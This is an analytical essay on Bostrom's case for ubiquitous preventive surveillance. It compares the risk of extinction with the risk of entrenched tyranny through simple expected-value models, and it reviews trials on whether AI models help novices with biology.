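# Ubiquitous Preventive Surveillance: How Total Utilitarian, Suffering-Focused, Rights-Based and Risk-Averse Views Judge It

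## The surveillance proposal and the two catastrophes it trades

Ubiquitous preventive surveillance is the real-time monitoring of everyone by a system that can stop acts of mass destruction before they happen. No state has built such a system. The current debate starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), which argues that technological progress may one day let ordinary individuals devastate civilization, and that only this kind of surveillance could then give general protection. The system would also give whoever controlled it a means of tyranny that no past dictator had. Building it might therefore make humanity less likely to destroy itself but more likely to fall under a permanent dictatorship. Moral theories disagree about when that trade is worth making.

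### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what comes out. People also cannot un-invent a technology, so they cannot put a ball back.

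His main illustration is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the right arrangement of a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

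In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he has to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, and other physicists will find the idea anyway. Even if he convinces the American government to close every physics department, some expelled students guess the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government then seizes glass and batteries, but people have hidden some, and many more remain in the ruins of bombed cities. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities. The surviving communities live with paid informants, police raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

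So the story ends in harsh surveillance that nobody planned and that arrives too late to save the cities, which is much of why the story is persuasive. But Bostrom chose the physics so that every milder remedy would fail. The story shows that such a world is conceivable, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

The vulnerable world hypothesis states the worry in general form: if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features of the present world:

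- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states where vital security interests are at stake.
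- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is a claim about what happens if development continues and these features stay as they are, not a prediction of doom. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

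### Why destructive individuals call for surveillance

Surveillance would not help with every black ball. Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the destruction comes about, and watching every citizen does little about three of his types. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating, as they would if a nuclear first strike were safe for the side that launched it. In Type-2b, many actors each do a little damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, the destruction is accidental, as when a physics experiment with a hidden flaw destroys the planet. A government that sees everything inside its own borders can still launch a first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make wars between states more likely. Polluters can be held to account afterwards, because emissions take time to build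 up. Monitoring for malice would not catch a dangerous experiment if the laboratory staff believed it was safe.

Type-1 is the "easy nukes" case, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can meet this condition by making moderate harm very easy or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could release a pathogen that killed billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

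Punishment cannot solve this problem, because these people do not fear it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people, and civilization could not survive if each of them destroyed a city.

The other remedies fall short. Halting all technological development would require stopping nearly all invention worldwide, and Bostrom considers permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this mostly delays the danger. Controls on materials work when the ingredients are rare, as with enriched uranium, but fail when they are as common as glass and batteries.

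Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to destroy civilization; it might be one or many thousands. Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, the risk falls by between a twentieth and a tenth. This matches his own figure of 5 or 10 per cent.

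The remaining option is interception, which means detecting the preparations and stopping them. For the worst cases, every country would have to take part, since a single release of the pathogen anywhere would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Bostrom therefore compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. The proposal requires effective global governance as well as surveillance.

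He says that ubiquitous surveillance is necessary for a *general* ability to deal with Type-1 black balls, but that targeted measures would be enough against some of them. He recommends starting with those measures: background checks in certain biology laboratories, better tracking of materials, and DNA synthesis sold as a service by a few closely monitored providers instead of done on machines that anyone can buy.

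### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the full system might look like. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one unseen guard could observe any inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device covered with cameras and microphones that point in many directions. (A footnote explains that the Orwellian name is deliberate.) The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in real time.

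When the software flags something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers are arrested or otherwise penalized only if they persist after repeated warnings, which happens in a small fraction of cases. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

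The sketch includes protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, while software and people watch the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that 100 random citizens could view an anonymized clip, which would go to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved a closer look. Another footnote describes a version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the surveillance tags. This would be much less intrusive but would miss anyone the list-makers failed to suspect.

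The cost figure that people quote from this passage depends on the price of monitoring one person for a year falling to around US$140. At that price, Bostrom writes, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary crime prevention alone. For eight billion people, the total is about US$1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't estimate what the system would have cost in 2019, and says only that it "may soon become" feasible and affordable.

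Seven years on, the technical half of that forecast looks sound. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology for industrial-scale observation is already in wide use. But Ball's worry differs from Bostrom's. He imagines American federal agencies using legally bought data to match protesters' anonymous accounts to their real names, and planting AI-run personas in their chat groups. Tools like these can find dissidents but may be nowhere near able to stop a lone attacker in a kitchen, so surveillance may well become good enough for repression before it is good enough for protection.

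### What Bostrom claims, and what critics say he claims

Bostrom concludes that his analysis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The reason should therefore carry about a tenth as much weight for someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance as for someone who is certain of it. He "offers no judgment" on whether these measures would be desirable, all things considered.

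He acknowledges that social control on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no rival system left as an example of a better way.

A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so a surveillance system that takes many years to build would have to exist already. Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving most of it unused. He concedes that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to use it that way. The danger is that people who do intend to could capture it.

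He gives two replies. One is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. The other is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. He presents both as possibilities, without evidence, and says further study is needed on how likely the safeguards are to work in practice.

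Many readers have taken Bostrom to be making a blunter claim. When he presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, Futurism reported that he thought mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* and reported him as suggesting that the world should adopt the tags. Bostrom told Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Some of the simplification was his own. In Amara's transcript of the talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, he defines a black ball as a technology that "invariably destroys" its inventors, omitting the words "or by default", which leave room for a remedy.

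The harshest reading comes from the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the magazine Reason (2025), Thiel lectured on the Antichrist and listed Bostrom among the "legionnaires" who want a world government in order to stop science. This misstates Bostrom's purpose. He calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", and surveillance and global governance appeal to him partly because they would make it safe to continue research. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now*, Thiel's interviewer reads out Bostrom's sentence on the need for global governance but inserts the list "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". The original sentence is about coordination between states.

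Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a more serious criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They call extreme policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" and warn that such ideas could help aspiring autocrats undermine democratic institutions. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the most likely makers of dangerous technology are armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states, which are often the ones that would run the surveillance. They also reject the choice between surveillance and ruin because they think societies have sometimes halted technologies. For example, a 1976 convention apparently curtailed research into weather modification for war.

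"Preferred solution" misstates the text, because Bostrom declines to recommend the system overall. But Cremer and Kemp have the better case about how the text is likely to be used. The article opens with a box of "Policy Implications" that lists the need for worldwide surveillance without the reasons against it. Bostrom admits to saying "almost nothing" about the downsides, explaining that they are already well known. A reader who wants to know whether anyone should build the Panopticon must therefore work out the case against it, which means deciding how bad each possible disaster would be.

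### Four different disasters

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three outcomes. *Civilizational devastation* is Bostrom's term for any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Entrenched totalitarianism* is a regime that has total control over its subjects and lasts for a very long time because no internal or external force can remove it.

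*Existential catastrophe* is a broader category. Bostrom's definition, which Cremer and Kemp quote, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, people can survive an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies Ord's definition and concludes that a surveillance state would be an existential catastrophe once it had emerged and stabilized.

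Surveillance can therefore lower existential risk by helping to prevent extinction and raise it by making entrenched totalitarianism more likely. A promise to "reduce existential risk" obscures this tradeoff. Calling both outcomes existential catastrophes also doesn't show which is worse. Extinction would leave no one alive, while entrenched totalitarianism may leave billions of people, over many generations, living lives that may be tolerable or dreadful.

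The distance between devastation and extinction matters just as much. Killing fifteen per cent of today's population would mean about 1.2 billion deaths and leave nearly seven billion people alive. By Bostrom's comparison, fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The economic part of the threshold is even further from extinction, since half of current world output is roughly what the world produced in the early 2000s. Bostrom defines a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns only existential catastrophe, but sets it aside because he thinks something far short of extinction would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance.

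That may be right for a person asking what would protect people alive today. For anyone mainly concerned with humanity's survival, the argument has a gap, because a system that prevented every devastation might prevent very few extinctions, depending on how often devastation leads to extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anybody can draw a clean line between the two. They say that whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history. Their doubt weakens confident claims on both sides, but it doesn't justify counting every devastation as an extinction.

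Four families of moral views weigh these outcomes differently. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live, so extinction is terrible chiefly because it would prevent an immense number of good lives. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, priority over creating happiness, so they may imply that a lasting tyranny is worse than extinction. Rights-based views hold that people have claims that nobody may override merely to produce a greater total good, which raises the question of whether a government may watch everyone at all, whatever the odds. Risk-averse views concern choice under uncertainty and give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so their verdict depends heavily on which of the two catastrophes is worse.

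## A simple model of the choice

Bostrom thinks that even if surveillance raised the risk of totalitarianism on balance, the increase "might be worth accepting" in exchange for protection against easy mass destruction. He gives no figures for the added risk or the protection. Four numbers are enough to test his claim and to compare how very different moral views judge the same case.

### The break-even ratio

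Suppose humanity has three possible futures: a long good future, with value *g*; extinction, with value zero; and misery under entrenched totalitarianism, with value −*m*. Surveillance lowers the chance of extinction by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of entrenched totalitarianism by *b* points. The three chances must add up to 100 per cent, so the chance of the good future rises by *a* − *b* points.

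The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Surveillance therefore changes expected value by

(*a* − *b*)·*g* − *b*·*m* = *a*·*g* − *b*·(*g* + *m*).

This is positive when *a*·*g* is larger than *b*·(*g* + *m*). Dividing both sides by *b*·*g* gives the condition on which surveillance wins:

*a*/*b* > 1 + *m*/*g*.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It includes the 1 because any probability that goes to tyranny could have gone to the good future, and the *m*/*g* because tyranny is also worse than extinction. If tyranny were exactly as bad as extinction, *m* would be zero, and surveillance would only need to reduce the risk of extinction by more than it raised the risk of tyranny. If tyranny were ten times as bad as the good future is good, surveillance would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than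 eleven percentage points for each point it added to the risk of tyranny.

Some people would prefer that humanity live under a tolerable dictatorship than go extinct. For them *m* is negative and the break-even ratio is below 1, so surveillance could be the better choice even if it made the good future less likely. If a careful early project prevented a more dangerous one, as Bostrom suggests it might, *b* would be zero or negative, and any reduction in extinction risk would be enough to favor surveillance.

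We can set extinction at zero without assuming that it is neutral. As Pettigrew (2022) notes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, adding the same amount to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of the choices. Only the differences between the values matter, so *g* is how much better the good future is than extinction, and *m* is how much worse tyranny is than extinction.

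Those distances still depend on what would follow extinction. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, thinks it more likely than not that some other species would eventually build a civilization on Earth if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. If that civilization would be good, human extinction would be a smaller loss than it seems, so *g* shrinks, *m* grows, and the break-even ratio rises.

### A standing example

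Suppose that without surveillance the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the chance of entrenched totalitarianism is 1 per cent. Surveillance halves the first to 5 per cent and doubles the second to 2 per cent. These numbers are invented and favourable to surveillance. The example leaves aside how well real evidence supports any estimate of *a* and *b*.

| Outcome | Value | Without surveillance | With surveillance |
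|---|---|---|---|
| Long good future | *g* | 89% | 93% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Entrenched totalitarianism | −*m* | 1% | 2% |

Here *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, so the actual ratio is 5. If tyranny is as bad as the good future is good (*m* = *g*), the break-even ratio is 2, and surveillance raises expected value from 0.88*g* to 0.91*g*. The break-even ratio, 1 + *m*/*g*, reaches 5 when *m* is four times *g*. If *m* is any larger, surveillance lowers expected value.

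The starting chances of 10 and 1 per cent do not affect this calculation, because someone who maximises expected value needs only the changes. A risk-averse person may also need the starting chances.

The rule compares percentage-point changes in the two risks and ignores proportional ones, so doubling the chance of tyranny can matter less than halving the chance of extinction, even though it sounds more significant. An argument that surveillance would "double the risk of permanent dictatorship" is therefore of little use without an estimate of the initial risk.

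### What one century of safety is worth

The example treats *g* as fixed, but the value of surviving this century depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad works out what this implies in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts from a model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

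Suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f*·*r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century's value plus the expected value of all later centuries. The expected gain is therefore *f*·*r* × *v*/*r* = *f*·*v*, which does not depend on *r*. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, and halving it is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

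A higher *r* increases the chance that this century's intervention saves the future, but because the risk stays high in later centuries, it also shortens the future that is saved. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so reducing the danger is worth no more in a more dangerous world, although most people expect it to be. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) shows how quickly constant risk adds up: a one-in-six risk each century, which is Ord's estimate for the present one, becomes an 84 per cent risk over a thousand years. For the same reason, a cut in one century's risk is very different from a cut in the risk over all time, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists confusing the two among the common errors in this field.

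In the standing example, *g* is not large enough to outweigh every objection. If surveillance runs for only one century and the extinction risk stays at 10 per cent a century after that, *g* is ten centuries, and surveillance is the worse choice once *m* exceeds forty. A tyranny would reach that threshold after four thousand years if each of its centuries were as bad as a good century is good.

That calculation assumes the tyranny is safe from the dangers that threaten everyone else. If it faced the same 10 per cent risk, it would also last about ten centuries on average. Then *m* would roughly equal *g*, and surveillance would be the better choice.

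Thorstad also considers a future that improves over time. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, halving a 10 per cent risk is worth five present centuries instead of half of one. If it grows with the square of the time, halving the risk is worth 95. Growth strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but lower risk strengthens it much more. Under the same quadratic growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when *r* is 20 per cent and nearly 50,000 when *r* is 0.2 per cent. Growth could also raise the stakes of tyranny if a regime's population grew along with its technology.

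### Making the system permanent

Bostrom's Panopticon would have to run for as long as the dangerous technology exists, not just for one century. If it lowers the risk in every century by the fraction *f*, Thorstad's model gives a gain of (*f*/(1 − *f*))·(*v*/*r*). Lowering a 10 per cent risk to 1 per cent for one century is worth nine-tenths of a century, while lowering it in every century is worth ninety centuries.

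But a permanent system could be captured in any century. Let *c* be the chance in each century that entrenched totalitarianism begins, whether by capture of the system or, in a world without one, by some other route. Each century then ends in extinction with probability *r*, in totalitarianism with probability *c*, and otherwise leads to another good century. When the run of good centuries ends, the odds of totalitarianism against extinction are *c* to *r*, so the probability that it ends in totalitarianism is *c*/(*r* + *c*). The expected number of good centuries before the run ends is (1 − *r* − *c*)/(*r* + *c*), which is the formula for the value of the future with *r* + *c* in place of *r*.

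| | Extinction per century | Tyranny per century | Expected good centuries | Eventual tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10% | 0.1% | about 9 | 1% |
| Permanent system | 1% | 0.5% | about 66 | 33% |

In this comparison, the system adds about 57 good centuries but raises the chance that humanity ends up under tyranny by 32 percentage points. Any method of preventing extinction would cause part of that rise, because humanity would live through more centuries in which a tyranny could begin.

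Suppose that a century of tyranny is as bad as a good century is good, and that a tyranny lasts *T* centuries on average. The rise in the chance of tyranny then lowers expected value by about 0.32·*T*, and the system is better overall only if *T* is below about 175 centuries, or 17,500 years, which is more than three times as long as recorded history. Above about 197 centuries, the world with the system is worth less than immediate extinction, which counts as zero. If each century of tyranny were ten times as bad, the limit of 17,500 years would fall to 1,750. If tyranny never ended, the system would be worse overall whatever its other benefits.

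A tyranny with a constant chance of ending lasts 175 centuries on average, which is the limit, if that chance is about 0.6 per cent a century. The free society under the system faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction. So the system loses only if the tyranny is harder to destroy than the free society it replaced. That might well be true of a regime with total control, but it is a strong assumption that needs a defence.

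The simple ratio is misleading here if applied carelessly. Per century, the system lowers the chance of extinction by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 0.4, a ratio of more than 22. That favours the system almost regardless of how bad tyranny is, but it leaves out the later centuries in which the small chance of capture recurs. Over all time, the chance of ending in extinction falls from 99 per cent to 67, and the chance of ending in tyranny rises by the same amount, a ratio of 1. That counts against the system if tyranny is any worse than extinction, but it leaves out the 57 extra good centuries that come before either ending. The break-even ratio is reliable when *a* and *b* cover a fixed period and *g* and *m* are the same size with or without surveillance. A permanent system breaks the second condition, so the calculation has to include the number of good centuries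 directly.

### Middling futures

Many possible futures fall between the long good future and misery, and a society under permanent observation would probably be one of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the long-term future might go well, gives a similar example. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization at all later times by 5 per cent. That loss outweighs the gain from avoiding a 1 per cent risk of extinction, even though nobody in the example ends up in a totalitarian state.

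Forethought splits the effect of any action into two parts. If *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future when humanity avoids it, the effect is the change in *P* times the old *K*, plus the change in *K* times the new *P*.

The same correction can cancel the gain from surveillance in the standing example. Suppose the good future is slightly less good under surveillance, because people are more guarded and dissent is rarer. With *m* = *g*, surveillance raised expected value by 0.03*g*. Since the good future has a 93 per cent chance of happening under surveillance, a loss of about 3.2 per cent in its quality cancels that gain. Even if tyranny were no worse than extinction, a loss of 4.3 per cent would cancel the gain. Many people would say privacy is worth much more to them than these amounts.

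Everyday loss of freedom weakens the case for the permanent system less, because that system multiplies the number of good centuries instead of adding four percentage points to the chance of having them. If tyranny lasts a hundred centuries, the permanent system is still the better choice unless constant observation removes more than about 37 per cent of the value of ordinary life. The objection that surveillance reduces everyday freedom is therefore strongest where the extinction risk that surveillance removes is small or short-lived.

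Preventing extinction can also be worth less than it seems because some of the futures that follow may be mediocre. In Pettigrew's model, a donor gives money to a fund that works for a long happy future. The gift lowers the chance of early extinction by six tiny units of probability. Three of these go to a long happy future, two to a future that is mediocre or merely shorter, and one to a long miserable future, because the fund may succeed only in making the future long. If the mediocre future were as good as the happy one, the gift would be worth making unless the miserable future were more than five times as bad as the happy one is good. But Pettigrew values the mediocre future at a millionth of the happy one, so the limit drops to about three.

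### Recovery from tyranny

The model assumes that tyranny never gives way to anything better, but historical dictatorships have been less durable. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that totalitarian regimes softened after a dictator's death, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, because news arrived of how much better people lived elsewhere. Caplan thinks this would not happen if every government were totalitarian or a single one ruled the world, and Bostrom has the same worry about a captured world government.

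Jebari and Adler summarise an opposing argument by the political scientist Alexander Wendt. He holds that people who are denied recognition as equals keep struggling for it, that suppressing them takes a lot of effort and resources, and that only a world state that recognises everyone can be stable in the long run. If so, a global tyranny would eventually break up. But universal surveillance can make suppression easy, so Wendt's reason for expecting a collapse is weakest in this case.

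Recovery would strengthen the case for the system, because it would shorten the tyranny and might give humanity further good centuries afterwards. The limit of 175 centuries leaves out this later benefit, so it is too strict if freed societies flourish.

### Risk that falls by itself

Of the model's assumptions, people who worry about extinction most often reject a constant *r*. Many of them believe we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when risk is high because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. They expect risk to drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad shows that the value of reducing risk then depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts. With a 20 per cent risk per century during the period and 0.1 per cent afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts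 two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts twenty. He compares the case to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, that person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

For surveillance the consequences are more awkward, because a temporary danger calls for a temporary system. Suppose that extinction risk is 10 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent on its own, while the chance of tyranny without a system stays at 0.1 per cent throughout. Without surveillance, humanity can expect about 405 good centuries. A system with the earlier figures (1 per cent extinction and 0.5 per cent capture) that people dismantle after the second century raises this to about 486. If they keep the system for ever, and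 it continues to remove nine-tenths of the extinction risk while the chance of capture stays at 0.5 per cent, capture becomes the main threat once the danger has passed. The expectation then falls to about 191 good centuries, less than half the figure without surveillance, even before counting any of the misery.

Even someone who gives this story only about a one-in-five chance, and the remaining probability to a constant 10 per cent risk, should expect as many good centuries without the permanent system as with it.

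Thorstad doubts the story because he finds too little reason to expect growing wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of space to reduce the danger by the required amount. Jebari and Adler reply that theories of international relations predict a worldwide system of governance, perhaps within a few centuries, and that such a system would reduce extinction risk by ending wars and arms races between great powers. Thorstad had accepted that political unity would help, but only by giving leaders up to twenty times as much reason to care about humanity's survival. Jebari and Adler answer that unity would change how states behave towards each other, whatever their leaders care about. This seems right, but they concede that nobody can say how much unity would reduce the risk. It would also do less to stop a lone attacker than to prevent a war.

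The temporary system is the best of the three options in the example, but it depends on somebody switching it off. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance architecture, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle".

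## How surveillance might change the chances of extinction and tyranny

The break-even ratio is useful only with values for *a* and *b*, the changes that surveillance makes to the chances of extinction and of entrenched totalitarianism. Nobody has measured either. Researchers have measured a few things that bear on *a*, such as how well beginners do in a laboratory, but the figures that bear on *b* are guesses, some of them careful.

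Surveillance can remove only the part of the extinction risk that comes from people it can stop. Call the whole risk *r*, the share of it that comes from individuals and small groups *s*, and the fraction of that share which the system removes *e*. Then

*a* = *r*·*s*·*e*.

In the standing example *r* is 10 per cent and *a* is 5 points, so *s*·*e* must be one half. Small groups would therefore have to account for at least half of all extinction risk, and if they accounted for exactly half, the system would have to remove all of that risk. If they account for a fifth and the system removes nine-tenths of that, *a* is 1.8 points. With *b* still at 1, and tyranny as bad as the good future is good, the ratio of *a* to *b* is 1.8, just short of the 2 needed to break even.

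### How close small groups are to mass destruction

Most of the evidence concerns biology, because a pathogen that spreads by itself could let a few people do damage far out of proportion to their resources. The main questions are how much skill this takes and whether AI now provides it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, without instruction, to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished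 the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

The internet group's result matters as much as the comparison, because about one beginner in fifteen finished the core tasks with only search engines and videos for guidance. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a lone attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion, and the tasks stop well short of a weapon.

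Some of the failures came from bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) rechecked the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the tasks. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, a step they could do entirely on a computer, and only 12 of those went on to succeed. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 per cent rather than the apparent 21, so a lack of manual skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other participants, and the reanalysis suggests that a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

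AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and that the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a defence, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The help AI gives experts may matter more than the help it gives beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that do some design work by themselves and let a specialist test far more designs than before. Trials of beginners do not measure this, and according to GovAI's *Five lessons from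 having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them.

Estimating the probability of disaster from laboratory results takes judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and some with expertise in biosecurity or virology. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A large outbreak here means one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and laboratory accidents count. That median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.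 In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such outbreak in a century is about 18 per cent. If one in a hundred of these outbreaks ended in extinction, a system that prevented all of them would have an *a* of roughly 0.2, compared with 5 in the standing example. One in a hundred is a high estimate, since COVID-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people without coming close to causing extinction.

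That estimate covers the technology of the next few years. Bostrom's argument concerns a future invention, and a forecast for 2028 doesn't show how likely such an invention is. So the case for a large *a* depends on how much weight someone gives the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Whom the system could stop

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, sorted would-be biological attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science nearly matches America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), they found that governments may block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly cannot block a state programme and have to deter it. Ideologically driven groups, by contrast, are fairly easy to disrupt and hard to deter.

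Surveillance is a means of disruption, so it works on the actors that RAND considers disruptable. It does much less against a government's own weapons laboratory, because that government would run the local part of the system and would not flag its own scientists. An international body could watch them instead, but only if the most powerful states let it in. Cremer and Kemp observe that armed forces and powerful states are the most likely to make dangerous technology. This lowers *s*, and better software would not raise it again.

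Recent cases of AI misuse support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the five that involved biology. All five users were scientists, one group had ties to a military research institute, and another user had state funding. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and whether the country had an active programme. A "freedom officer" watching a biologist through a tag would see the research but might not be able to tell whether it was for a weapon.

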